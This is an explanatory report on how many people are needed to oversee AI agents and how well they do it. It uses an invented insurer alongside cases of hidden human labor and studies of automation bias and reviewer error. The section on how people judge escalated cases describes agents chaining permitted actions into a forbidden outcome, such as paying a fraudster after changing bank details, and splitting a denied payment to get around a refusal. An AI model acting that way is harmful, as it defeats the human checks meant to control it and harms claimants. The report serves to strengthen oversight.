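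The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that she is busy every minute and that each robot needs her just as she finishes with the one before. The queueing figures above show what happens when people have no slack. Later versions of the formula therefore count the time a robot waits for attention as part of the interaction time. If each robot waits one minute, the fan-out in the example drops from six to five. She may also need time to remember what a robot was doing, which lengthens each interaction as the number of robots grows.

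A claims agent can start on the next claim while a person works on one it has escalated, so the insurer should leave out the "+ 1".

### Anthropic's employees and their agents

Anthropic's staff work with agents differently, because the agents keep coming back to the same person for instructions. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports from the company's own records that by August 2026, interactive agents, those that an employee directs, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) adds that the ratio was 19 to 1 in the research groups, and that neither figure includes agents that run undirected.

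Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that waiting for a person accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude. A ratio of hours therefore depends heavily on whether it includes the waiting. Six hours of work would mean sessions that stayed open for 30 hours, while six hours of open sessions would contain only 1.2 hours of work.

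Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck for what the agents produce. They are probably right, but the 80% of time that agents spend waiting is weak evidence, because a session also sits idle while its owner eats lunch or sleeps. The figure also can't be used to calculate fan-out, because it combines the time a person spends on an agent with the time the agent waits for her to get to it. If all of the waiting were interaction time, an agent would need four minutes of attention for each minute of work and the fan-out would be 1.25, which is hard to reconcile with employees running several agents at once.

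Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, since a waiting agent uses little computing power and draws no salary. An insurer should ignore its agents' idle time and worry about how long claimants wait.

The amount the agents write is better evidence for the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues converted a week of output into reading time at 250 words a minute, and Hochstein gives the results by department. Reading everything would take an employee in marketing and communications 12 hours, one in legal and policy 26, one in finance 43, and one in engineering and research 424. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading could read about 9% of it. People in that position can only sample the work or have other agents check it.

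Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which includes writing specifications for groups of agents, setting agents to review one another and building tools to monitor them, such as an agent that sorts other agents' requests. The share of interactive Claude sessions spent on meta-work rose from 10% in the autumn of 2025 to 22% in the spring of 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. These are shares of sessions, not of working time. Employees may spend much less than 22% of their working day managing agents, since some of these sessions run with little attention, or more, since reading and meetings happen outside them.

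The staffing formula for the insurer leaves out meta-work. People also have to maintain the agents' instructions, adjust the thresholds and find out why escalations have suddenly doubled. If this takes a tenth as much time as claims and audits, the insurer needs 165 people instead of 150.

### Why the ratios can't be compared

Waymo's 43 cars per assistant and Anthropic's six agent hours per human hour are not directly comparable, so they don't show that Waymo has gone much further. A Waymo assistant spends her shift answering questions from cars, while an Anthropic employee also does work of her own and decides what the agents should do. Waymo's figure also counts cars the company owns, whereas Anthropic's counts the hours agents were in use.

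The insurer's example shows how much the method of counting matters. Suppose its agents take 3 minutes per claim, a new model does the same work in 30 seconds, and the insurer keeps 1,000 copies ready in either case. The escalation rate and the staff stay the same.

| Way of counting | 3 minutes per claim | 30 seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Agents one person can keep up with (fan-out) | 6.3 | 1.0 |
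| Agent hours per productive human hour | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| Copies ready per person on duty | 12 | 12 |
| Claims per person per day | 667 | 667 |

People do the same work with either model, but the first two rows make the faster one appear to need six times as much supervision because it reaches its next hard claim sooner. The third row would double if the insurer rented another 1,000 copies and left them idle. The economists' span of 250 agents differs from these figures because it measures agents by how much human work they replace.

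Claims per person is the most useful of these figures for an insurer, but it can't be applied to another business because handling times differ. A claim might take a person 12 minutes, while a request from a car might take a few seconds. Claims per person also rises when agents fail to escalate claims that they should. If the insurer's agents escalated only 2,000 claims a day and guessed at the other 2,000, it would need 83 people instead of 150, and each would appear to cover 1,205 claims instead of 667. A buyer comparing two systems should therefore ask for the escalation rate, the handling time and the number of missed exceptions found in audits, and work out the ratio from those.

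## Finding human work hidden behind a claim of automation

A supplier's escalation rate and handling time are useful only if they count everyone who works on the claims, and some suppliers leave people out. In *pseudo-automation*, a seller presents a service as automatic while hidden workers do some or all of the work. If the insurer bought its agents from such a supplier, someone in a call center might be deciding claims that the supplier lists as settled by software.

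Disclosed human backup is different, because the buyer can allow for it. Waymo publishes the number of its remote assistants. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes how OpenAI's web agent Operator handed control back to the user when it needed a password or payment details. But a supplier that mentions "some human support" still misleads its customers if people do 70% of the work.

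People also work on AI systems without doing the customer's job. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, but the model still wrote the answers those users received. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) introduces a book about Venezuelans who label the data that AI systems learn from. A simple way to separate such work from pseudo-automation is to ask whether customers' orders would still be filled if the workers all went home. Under pseudo-automation they would not, but a service would carry on, at least for a while, without the people who label its training data.

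The best-known fake is the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine that toured Europe and America for about 85 years. The Straits Times' *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026) recalls that a small human player sat inside, and that audiences had seen so many new machines do astonishing things that one more seemed plausible. Buyers of AI are in a similar position today. Amazon later used the name for a website that openly distributed small online jobs to people. Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri call the unseen labor behind such services "ghost work", and Astra Taylor calls sham automation "fauxtomation".

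In 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Engineer.ai, a start-up advertising an AI that built apps, relied mainly on human engineers. People Matters also mentions EvenUp, a legal technology start-up that reportedly used people for much of the work it credited to AI.

### Nate and Presto

Nate sold an app that promised to complete a purchase from any online shop with a single tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this without human help, and raised more than $40 million. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center made the purchases by hand. Saniger pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI*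 (2025), and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The SEC (2025), the US securities regulator, has brought a parallel civil case. It alleges that one investor asked Saniger in writing how often a human had to get involved. Saniger replied with a success rate of 93% to 97%, "assuming we had a user base that fairly represents the entire world". Nate had no such user base, and people were completing virtually all of its real orders by hand. The investor also tried the app, and the purchase appeared to work. According to the SEC, Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete investors' orders quickly.

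In June 2021, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That autumn, Nate began to use bots, simple programs that work only on particular websites. In June 2022, a news report cast doubt on Nate's claims, and the company then failed to raise more money. It closed in January 2023, and its investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

Presto's case is more instructive for a buyer, because its software did part of the job and its misleading figure measured something real. The company sold Presto Voice, which takes orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), the first version based on Presto's own technology used software to turn the customer's speech into text and to speak the confirmation, but workers in places such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered every order. In a more advanced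 version, which Presto began to test in June 2023, workers entered about 70% of orders.

Presto nevertheless told investors that the product eliminated human order taking, and reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95%. That rate counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. In December 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating, Presto disclosed that the rate averaged only 85%. At the reported rate, people would have stepped in on fewer than 50 of every 1,000 orders. At the 85% average, restaurant staff stepped in on 150, and in the first version of the product, remote workers also entered all 1,000.

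The hidden workers also made the AI look more accurate. In 2022, a Presto executive told a colleague that accuracy was not a major concern with humans in the loop, and could reach 95% or more. A restaurant that checked its orders would have measured the combined accuracy of the workers and the software, and learned little about how accurate the software would be alone.

Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the rules again and imposed no fine after considering its poor finances.

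### Two stories that went further than the evidence

Amazon's Just Walk Out lets shoppers take goods and leave, and uses cameras and sensors to calculate the bill. According to Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024), a sentence from a Gizmodo report went viral in April 2024. It said the system relied on more than 1,000 people in India "watching and labeling videos". Many readers took this to mean that these workers were following shoppers on camera and writing their receipts.

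Amazon denies this, saying that its staff label shopping data to improve the models and don't watch live video to generate receipts. A spokesperson added that staff may also check a small minority of visits when the software can't determine with confidence what a shopper took.

Both accounts allow for a good deal of human work, since someone can check a recording after the shopper has left. By Amazon's account, if the staff all went home, most receipts would still arrive, but the doubtful ones would be late or wrong. This is ordinary escalation, and the dispute is about how much of it there was. Amazon's phrase "small minority" doesn't settle that, because it could describe either the insurer's 4% or a rate of 30%. Amazon kept selling the system to smaller shops, while its own Fresh grocery stores switched to a cart that tallies the shopping.

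The story about Builder.ai has less support. When the company went bankrupt in 2025, many outlets reported that it had used 700 engineers in India to impersonate AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* corrects its earlier report after interviews with former employees. About 15 engineers had built a real code generator that ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Builder.ai also sold the services of 500 to 1,000 outsourced developers, who built apps for its customers. The figure of 700 probably came from them. The Financial Times traced the claim to a social media post by a cryptocurrency enthusiast.

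Former employees have a reason to defend their work, but the details they gave are specific, and the company had advertised a "network of geeks" as early as 2021. The suspicion still had some basis, because Builder.ai used to be called Engineer.ai, which the Wall Street Journal wrote about in 2019. The company collapsed for a different reason. It had told lenders to expect $220 million in 2024 sales, but the real figure was about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025).

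The Pragmatic Engineer adds that such a fake would have made no sense by 2024. Customers would notice if a simple request took 10 to 30 minutes, and developers under pressure to answer faster would use an AI to write the code. The Straits Times column goes further, declaring that "the era of humans pretending to be machines is over". That is probably right for writing and coding, which models now do cheaply. It is less convincing for work that software still often gets wrong, where a supplier can automate most cases without disclosing that people handle the rest. A buyer today should worry more about a supplier understating how much human help its AI gets than about a call center posing as an AI.

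### Why firms hide their workers

Investors often want to see a product demonstrated before they pay for the engineering, so a start-up founder may have people do the work out of sight until the technology works. This is a reasonable way to find out whether anyone wants the product, provided that the investors know about it.

The workers' answers can also become training data. When a worker reads "two burgers, no onions" and enters the order, the company gets an example of a request with the correct response. Collecting these examples is a legitimate reason to start with people, but it can also become an excuse to keep them. After the 2022 news report, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026), Saniger allegedly said that Nate used people only for payment risks, training and unusual purchases. A buyer can test this kind of explanation by asking what share of requests people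 handled each month. If that share isn't falling, people are still running the service, even if they are also producing training data.

Low-paid workers can cost less than the engineers needed to automate their work, especially at first. As an invented example, suppose a worker earns £3 an hour and settles five claims in that time, while the engineers cost £1 million a year. At 500 claims a day, the workers cost about £110,000 a year, far less than the engineers. The engineers become cheaper only above about 4,600 claims a day, and only if their software works. Hidden labor is therefore most tempting during a small trial, when a buyer is deciding whether to sign.

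Finally, investors pay more for software than for a staffed service, because software can serve many more customers without many more employees. The SEC argued that Nate's claim about neural networks mattered to investors partly because it suggested how far the technology could scale. Presto promoted its voice product to investors and played down the tablets that brought in most of its revenue.

### Legal action

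The cases against Presto and Saniger concern what they told investors. According to Quinn Emanuel, Saniger's is the first case over false AI disclosures to move towards a trial instead of a settlement, so lawyers will watch it closely. As of June 2026, the court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November.

Business customers have some protection too. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, started more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. Many of the most recent cases involve claims made to other businesses. The agency has also charged vendors that supplied deceptive marketing material for other companies to use.

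Those numbers don't measure how common pseudo-automation is, because hiding human workers is only one way to make a false claim about AI. In April 2026, for example, US prosecutors charged an AI company's executives in what they presented as an AI fraud, but the charges concern sham transactions and false revenue, as Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) points out.

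Legal action is also slow, so a buyer has to do its own checking before it signs. The investor asked about Nate in February 2020, and the charges came in April 2025, more than two years after the company closed.

### How to check a supplier

The insurer should first ask for the number of human interventions per case, using its own definition of an intervention as anything a person does to a claim before the result goes out, whoever employs that person. Presto's figure left out interventions that this definition would count. The count must include work by people at subcontractors and at any company whose software the supplier resells. Before Presto had its own system, it resold another company's without knowing in detail how much that company relied on people. The insurer should also ask for the records of every claim from a past week that it picks at random, because a supplier can choose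 an average that makes its system look good.

The second figure to request is human minutes per case, because an intervention can take two seconds or twenty minutes. Wages and invoices provide a check on the answer. Suppose the supplier settles 96,000 claims a day and says its people spend five minutes each on 1% of them. That is 80 hours of work a day, which 14 people could do at about six productive hours each. If the invoices show 200 operators, they have about 1,200 productive hours a day, and the supplier needs to explain what they do with the rest. This is probably the hardest check to cheat, because the supplier has to pay its workers.

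The insurer should then find out who does the work and where. It needs to know this anyway, because claim files contain medical records and bank details. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to Nate's automation figures and told employees the figures were a trade secret. A supplier may have good reasons to keep its model secret, but they don't justify hiding how many people open its customers' files.

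Response times can reveal people whom the supplier hasn't mentioned. Software takes about as long at night as during the day, whereas people change shifts and take holidays. The insurer should sort the claims that the supplier reports as automatic by hour of day and look at every response time, because a median can hide the slow ones. If software settles 90% of these claims in 10 seconds and people take 12 minutes over the others, the median is still 10 seconds, although the average is 81. Slow answers at certain hours are only a reason to ask more questions, since busy software slows down too. Steady times don't prove much either, because the supplier can staff a night shift or delay the fast answers.

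A sudden load is harder to prepare for. The contract should let the insurer send twice the usual number of claims for two hours without warning. Suppose that 10,000 claims normally arrive each hour and hidden workers settle 1,000 of them, which keeps 200 people busy. During the test, 2,000 claims an hour need a person, but the 200 workers can still settle only 1,000, so about 2,000 claims are waiting when the test ends. A supplier without hidden workers can usually handle the extra claims by renting more computing power. Nate faced an unplanned version of this test when a natural disaster struck the Philippines in October 2021. According to PhilSTAR Life, prosecutors say that purchases piled up and Nate set up another call center in Romania.

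The supplier could also keep its times down by letting the software guess, so the insurer should include claims to which it already knows the answers and compare the error rate with that of a normal day. It should mix these with real claims and send them through ordinary accounts, because a supplier that recognizes a test can give it special treatment, as Saniger allegedly did for the investors on his list.

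### What a hidden share does to the buyer's plans

Suppose the supplier reports that 4% of claims need a person, and the insurer hires 134 people to settle them. Each person can settle 30 claims a day, at 12 minutes a claim and six productive hours a day. The supplier's own workers settle another 10% of claims without telling the insurer, which notices nothing as long as those workers stay. If the supplier then goes bankrupt, or the insurer learns who is reading its files and forbids it, the insurer has to settle those claims itself. These figures are invented and leave out audits.

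| Share settled by hidden workers | Claims a day that need a person | People the insurer needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 134 |
| 2% | 6,000 | 200 |
| 10% | 14,000 | 467 |
| 50% | 54,000 | 1,800 |

With a hidden share of 10%, the insurer has fewer than a third of the people it needs, and its backlog grows by almost 10,000 claims a day. Even a hidden share of 2% raises the number of people it needs by half.

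A successful trial is weak evidence that the system will work at a larger scale. If hidden workers handle 10% of claims, a trial with 2,000 claims a day leaves them 200, which seven people can settle. At 100,000 claims a day, the supplier needs 334 people. If it can't find the other 327 in time, it can pass the extra claims to the insurer, which will at least notice them. It can also let the software settle them, in which case the escalation rate stays at 4% and the software's wrong decisions add to the missed exceptions.

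The insurer should therefore include all the human minutes in its staffing formula, even those the supplier pays for, and treat the result as the number of people the work takes. It can then decide how many of them to employ itself, and agree in the contract how much notice the supplier must give before withdrawing the rest. A notice period won't help if the supplier goes bankrupt, so the insurer also needs a plan for covering the supplier's share of the work.

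## How well people judge the cases they receive

The staffing formula counts a claim as finished once a person has decided it, even if the decision is wrong. Following one claim from the moment it reaches a person helps show how good those decisions are likely to be.

An agent has escalated a burst-pipe claim because the surveyor's report contradicts the claimant, and it recommends rejecting the claim. The claims handler has read nothing yet and has 12 minutes. Even if she spent all of them reading, at 250 words a minute she would get through only 3,000 words of the file, so she depends on a summary, usually one the agent wrote. She has to judge the recommendation without simply adopting it, and the insurer's systems then have to act on her decision.

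An accurate summary can still hide a problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with actions that are harmless on their own but together complete something the user has forbidden. For example, an agent might change a claimant's bank details on Monday, after an email from a fraudster, and ask a handler to approve the payment on Tuesday. If she sees only Tuesday's request, she finds the amount correct and approves it.

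The handler's refusal also has to block the outcome, whatever route the agent takes to it. Salerno and colleagues ask what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. If the handler refuses a payment and the agent can then send the same money in two smaller payments, she has no real power over the claim.

### Automation bias and anchoring

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

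*Anchoring* is the tendency of a person's judgment to stay close to the first figure or opinion they see. A handler who reads "£4,000" before she values a ruined carpet may settle near £4,000, whether an agent or a colleague wrote the figure.

Small details of screen design can strengthen the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. If the insurer's handlers can accept a recommendation with one click but have to fill in a form to reject it, they will accept some wrong recommendations because of the form.

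Evidence that seems to support a wrong suggestion may make it harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then revise their answers after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. When the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought that none of the sources supported the AI kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with only 8 of 23 for those who thought that at least one source supported it. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI convincing may have read its sources generously, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference.

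Explanations don't reliably protect people from an AI's errors either. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly help.

Other evidence suggests that professionals resist wrong AI advice better than this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. In a trial with pathologists, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that adopting a wrong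 AI answer did harm in only 0.2% of observations.

That last figure looks small partly because it counts every observation, including those in which the AI was right. Counted the same way, Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong in 17 of 736 decisions, or 2.3%. But those 17 were 35% of the 48 decisions in which the physician had the right answer and the AI was wrong. An insurer that wants to know whether its handlers can resist a bad recommendation needs the second kind of figure.

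### Rare errors and repeated requests

Someone who reviews settled claims for six hours a day, at six minutes each, checks 60 a day. If 3% are wrong, she should see about two errors a day. If the agents improve until only 0.1% are wrong, she will see one about every 17 working days, and it is hard to stay alert for errors that rare. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

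*Approval fatigue* has a different cause. People who answer many requests stop paying attention to what they approve, which probably explains why the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The kind of request seems to matter too. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Plans may be wrong more often, but they also give people more to consider.

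Fatigue makes approval rates hard to interpret. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may come from habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A 99% approval rate could mean that the agents are excellent or that the handlers are tired, so a manager who relaxes the agents' limits because of it might be relying on approvals that nobody properly considered.

### Does overseeing wear people down?

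The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave an early account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes her as arguing that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skill and their awareness of the situation, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. A handler who once saw ordinary burst-pipe claims every day but now sees only strange ones has less to compare them with.

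Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI erodes the attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the work that people need to oversee an agent, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, developers train agents on those approvals, and the agents then produce more such summaries.

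Some steps in this argument rest on measurements. One study measured endoscopists' skills after exposure to AI, and another found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A third found that developers who oversee coding agents use shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

The conclusion goes beyond those measurements. The endoscopists and essay writers were using AI to do their own work rather than supervising agents all day, and a developer who takes a shortcut has not necessarily lost an ability. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and the reports of overseers' boredom include an anonymous Reddit post. The drop among Anthropic's testers is closer to a direct measurement of overseers' fatigue, but it happened within one session and might reverse after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues are probably right that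 attention fades during a shift, but it is much less certain that months of oversight cause lasting harm.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

Even an attentive reviewer may miss an AI error. She can also make a set of decisions worse through *false overrides*, which change correct AI decisions into wrong ones.

A reviewer who seems competent can still add more errors than she removes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agents decide 1,000 insurance claims and get 20 wrong. The reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions. She corrects 12 decisions but overturns about 20 of the 980 that were right, which leaves the insurer with about 28 wrong decisions instead of 20.

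To find when review helps, let e be the share of decisions the AI gets wrong, d the share of those errors the reviewer repairs, and f the share of correct decisions she spoils. Per claim, she repairs ed and spoils (1 − e)f. Review reduces the number of errors only if

ed > (1 − e)f, or equivalently f < de/(1 − e).

As the AI improves, e shrinks, so the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions to override by mistake. The rate of false overrides that the insurer can tolerate falls almost in proportion to e. In this table, the reviewer still catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct decisions.

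| AI errors in 1,000 claims | Repaired | Spoiled | Errors after review | Review helps only if false overrides are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 12 | 20 | 28 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 20 | 20 | 0.06% |

When the AI gets about 3.2% of claims wrong, this reviewer introduces about as many errors as she corrects. In the earlier example, the insurer's agents got 3.1% of their settled claims wrong, so having her check all 96,000 would be expensive and leave the number of errors about the same.

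Escalated claims are different because the agents would have got half of them wrong. In 1,000 such claims, the same reviewer would repair 300 errors and spoil 10 correct decisions. Even if the claims were so hard that she wrongly overrode 20% of the correct recommendations, she would spoil only 100. A person's time does far more good on claims that a good escalation rule has selected than on ordinary finished work.

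In practice, the condition requires more than half of the reviewer's overrides to be right. In the example, only 12 of about 32 are. The insurer can check this by having experienced people decide the overridden claims again without seeing who made which decision.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may not help, because suspicion tends to make them override more correct decisions as well as catch more errors. If the reviewer catches 80% of the 20 errors but wrongly overrides 4% of the correct decisions, she corrects 16 errors and introduces 39. Requiring a second handler to confirm each override works better in theory. Suppose the reviewer works at her original rates, and the second handler upholds 90% of the right overrides and 30% of the wrong ones. Together they correct 11 errors and introduce six, which leaves 15 errors instead of 28, and the second handler reviews only about 32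 of every 1,000 claims.

A reviewer who approves everything never overturns a correct decision, so approval fatigue can even improve average results. But the insurer is then paying for reviews in which no one checks the cases.

### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of over 100 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. It measured differences between averages in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, by 0.23. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that the result depended on which was better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, and where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

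Much of that work predates capable language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read newer experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the earlier work, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself, and it falls to 0.20 without the outliers. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. This is consistent with giving people whole cases instead of having them check everything, although these comparisons can't establish what caused the difference.

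Recent medical trials mostly fit this pattern. In the trial by Chanda and colleagues, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. But the published counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time.

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave 101 American physicians six cases each, based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Access to AI improved the physicians' plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out good recommendations that the AI had given them. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI did as they had used it. So the physicians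 knew things that the AI missed, and the disappointing result came from how they combined its suggestions with their own knowledge.

In these trials, people wrote an answer with an AI's help. The insurer's reviewer receives a finished decision and may have less time, so the results are only a rough guide to her performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) also describes an earlier trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care but needed more time. A similar slowdown among reviewers would raise the handling time in the staffing formula.

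### The case for removing reviewers

If an AI is better than its reviewers and most of their overrides are wrong, removing the reviewers saves money and reduces errors. An August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA, reposted as Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, applies this argument to doctors. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), it argues that keeping people in the loop may lead to worse outcomes, and that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical tasks by 2030. Advisory Board (2026) lists the piece's authors as the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and Neal Khosla, who runs the company Curai Health. Both Khoslas could profit from autonomous medical AI, so the evidence needs careful checking.

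Some of that evidence makes the AI look better than it would in practice. Medical Economics describes a comparison in which a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians worked without the colleagues, textbooks and internet access they normally have.

The evidence on approval prompts is stronger. In Anthropic's study, the automatic checker blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the checker allowed. Adding the testers' refusals to the checker's would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943, out of 1,053. Those six might matter, but people could probably do more good elsewhere than by answering dozens of prompts for so small a gain.

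The main reply is that average accuracy counts every error equally. In the example of 1,000 claims, the reviewer repairs 12 errors and creates about 20. She still reduces the total loss if the errors she repairs cost on average more than 1.6 times as much as the ones she creates. One of the 12 might be a rejected fire claim that leaves a family without a home, while most of the 20 are small overpayments.

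Wu and colleagues similarly argue that patient safety depends on how often an AI fails, how badly and in what way. Recommendations from the systems they tested could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test, which a reviewer can easily overlook if she checks only what the AI wrote. The risk of rare disasters justifies having a reviewer only if she catches them, and she can also cause one by overriding an agent that has correctly refused to pay a fraudster.

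Appeals are a better reason to keep human reviewers. Claimants who appeal often bring new facts, and appealed decisions are more likely to be wrong than decisions picked at random. If 30% of appealed decisions are wrong, the same reviewer corrects 180 in every 1,000 and wrongly overturns 14. The insurer could therefore stop routine review of small settled claims and still have people decide appeals and very large claims.

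Others appeal to principle or experience. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution based on medicine's decades of work on quality improvement. Whyte's claim is about what patients are owed, so accuracy scores can't refute it, but it also doesn't show that a doctor's review makes an AI's diagnosis more accurate.

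### Which remedies work

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI's, to prevent anchoring. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this order with 70 clinicians. Those who judged before seeing the AI's answer scored 82%, and those who saw it first scored 85%, compared with 75% for clinicians without AI and 87% for the AI alone. The gap between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was too small to detect a difference below about ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, though, the clinicians who judged first did significantly worse, by 8.9 points.

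Judging first can still be useful. The AI in the trial was usually right, so being pulled towards its answer usually helped, but judging first should be more valuable when the AI is often wrong. The trial also found that the AI anchored on clinicians' answers. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's answer, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the insurer asks handlers to judge first, it should hide their answers from the agent.

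Planted errors are known mistakes that the insurer mixes into the real work to see who notices them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break or retraining. They cite research on airport baggage screening, where projected images of threats measure screeners' performance. Anthropic's study shows that planting errors can measure attention to an agent's requests, but not that it improves attention. A single handler's score is also imprecise. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

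The testers did worse after many prompts, which indirectly supports limiting workloads, but in Yan's experiment people who saw fewer prompts approved a larger share of the bad ones. A limit that suits coding prompts may also be wrong for claims that take 12 minutes each. The insurer could plot its handlers' errors against hours worked and set a limit where errors begin to rise. This can be expensive, since cutting the productive day from six hours to four would raise the number of people needed for escalated claims from 134 to 200.

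The case for rotation is mostly theoretical. Mitchell and colleagues propose moving people between tasks, or between work with AI and work without it. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) suggests occasionally giving work that AI could do back to people, so that they keep their skills. Neither paper tests its proposal.

Better case summaries are the most promising of these remedies, and some direct evidence supports them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* compared an ordinary log with a display of the same evidence arranged to show what the pending action would cause. People who used the display understood more and decided faster. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, although the sample was too small to be sure of that difference. In the bank-details example, such a display would show the handler that the payment will use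 bank details that were changed by email yesterday. The insurer should take these facts from its own records, because an agent that has misread the policy will repeat the mistake in its summary.

### A day of nothing but hard cases

In the earlier staffing example, a handler decided 30 claims in a six-hour day, and half of them took only 4 minutes each. Once the agents learn to settle those quick claims, she decides 18 claims a day, all of them hard. Both days count as six hours of work in the formula, but the second will probably feel harder. The quick claims gave her short rests and regular decisions she could be sure about. Without them, she spends the whole day on contradictory evidence, suspected fraud and distressed claimants.

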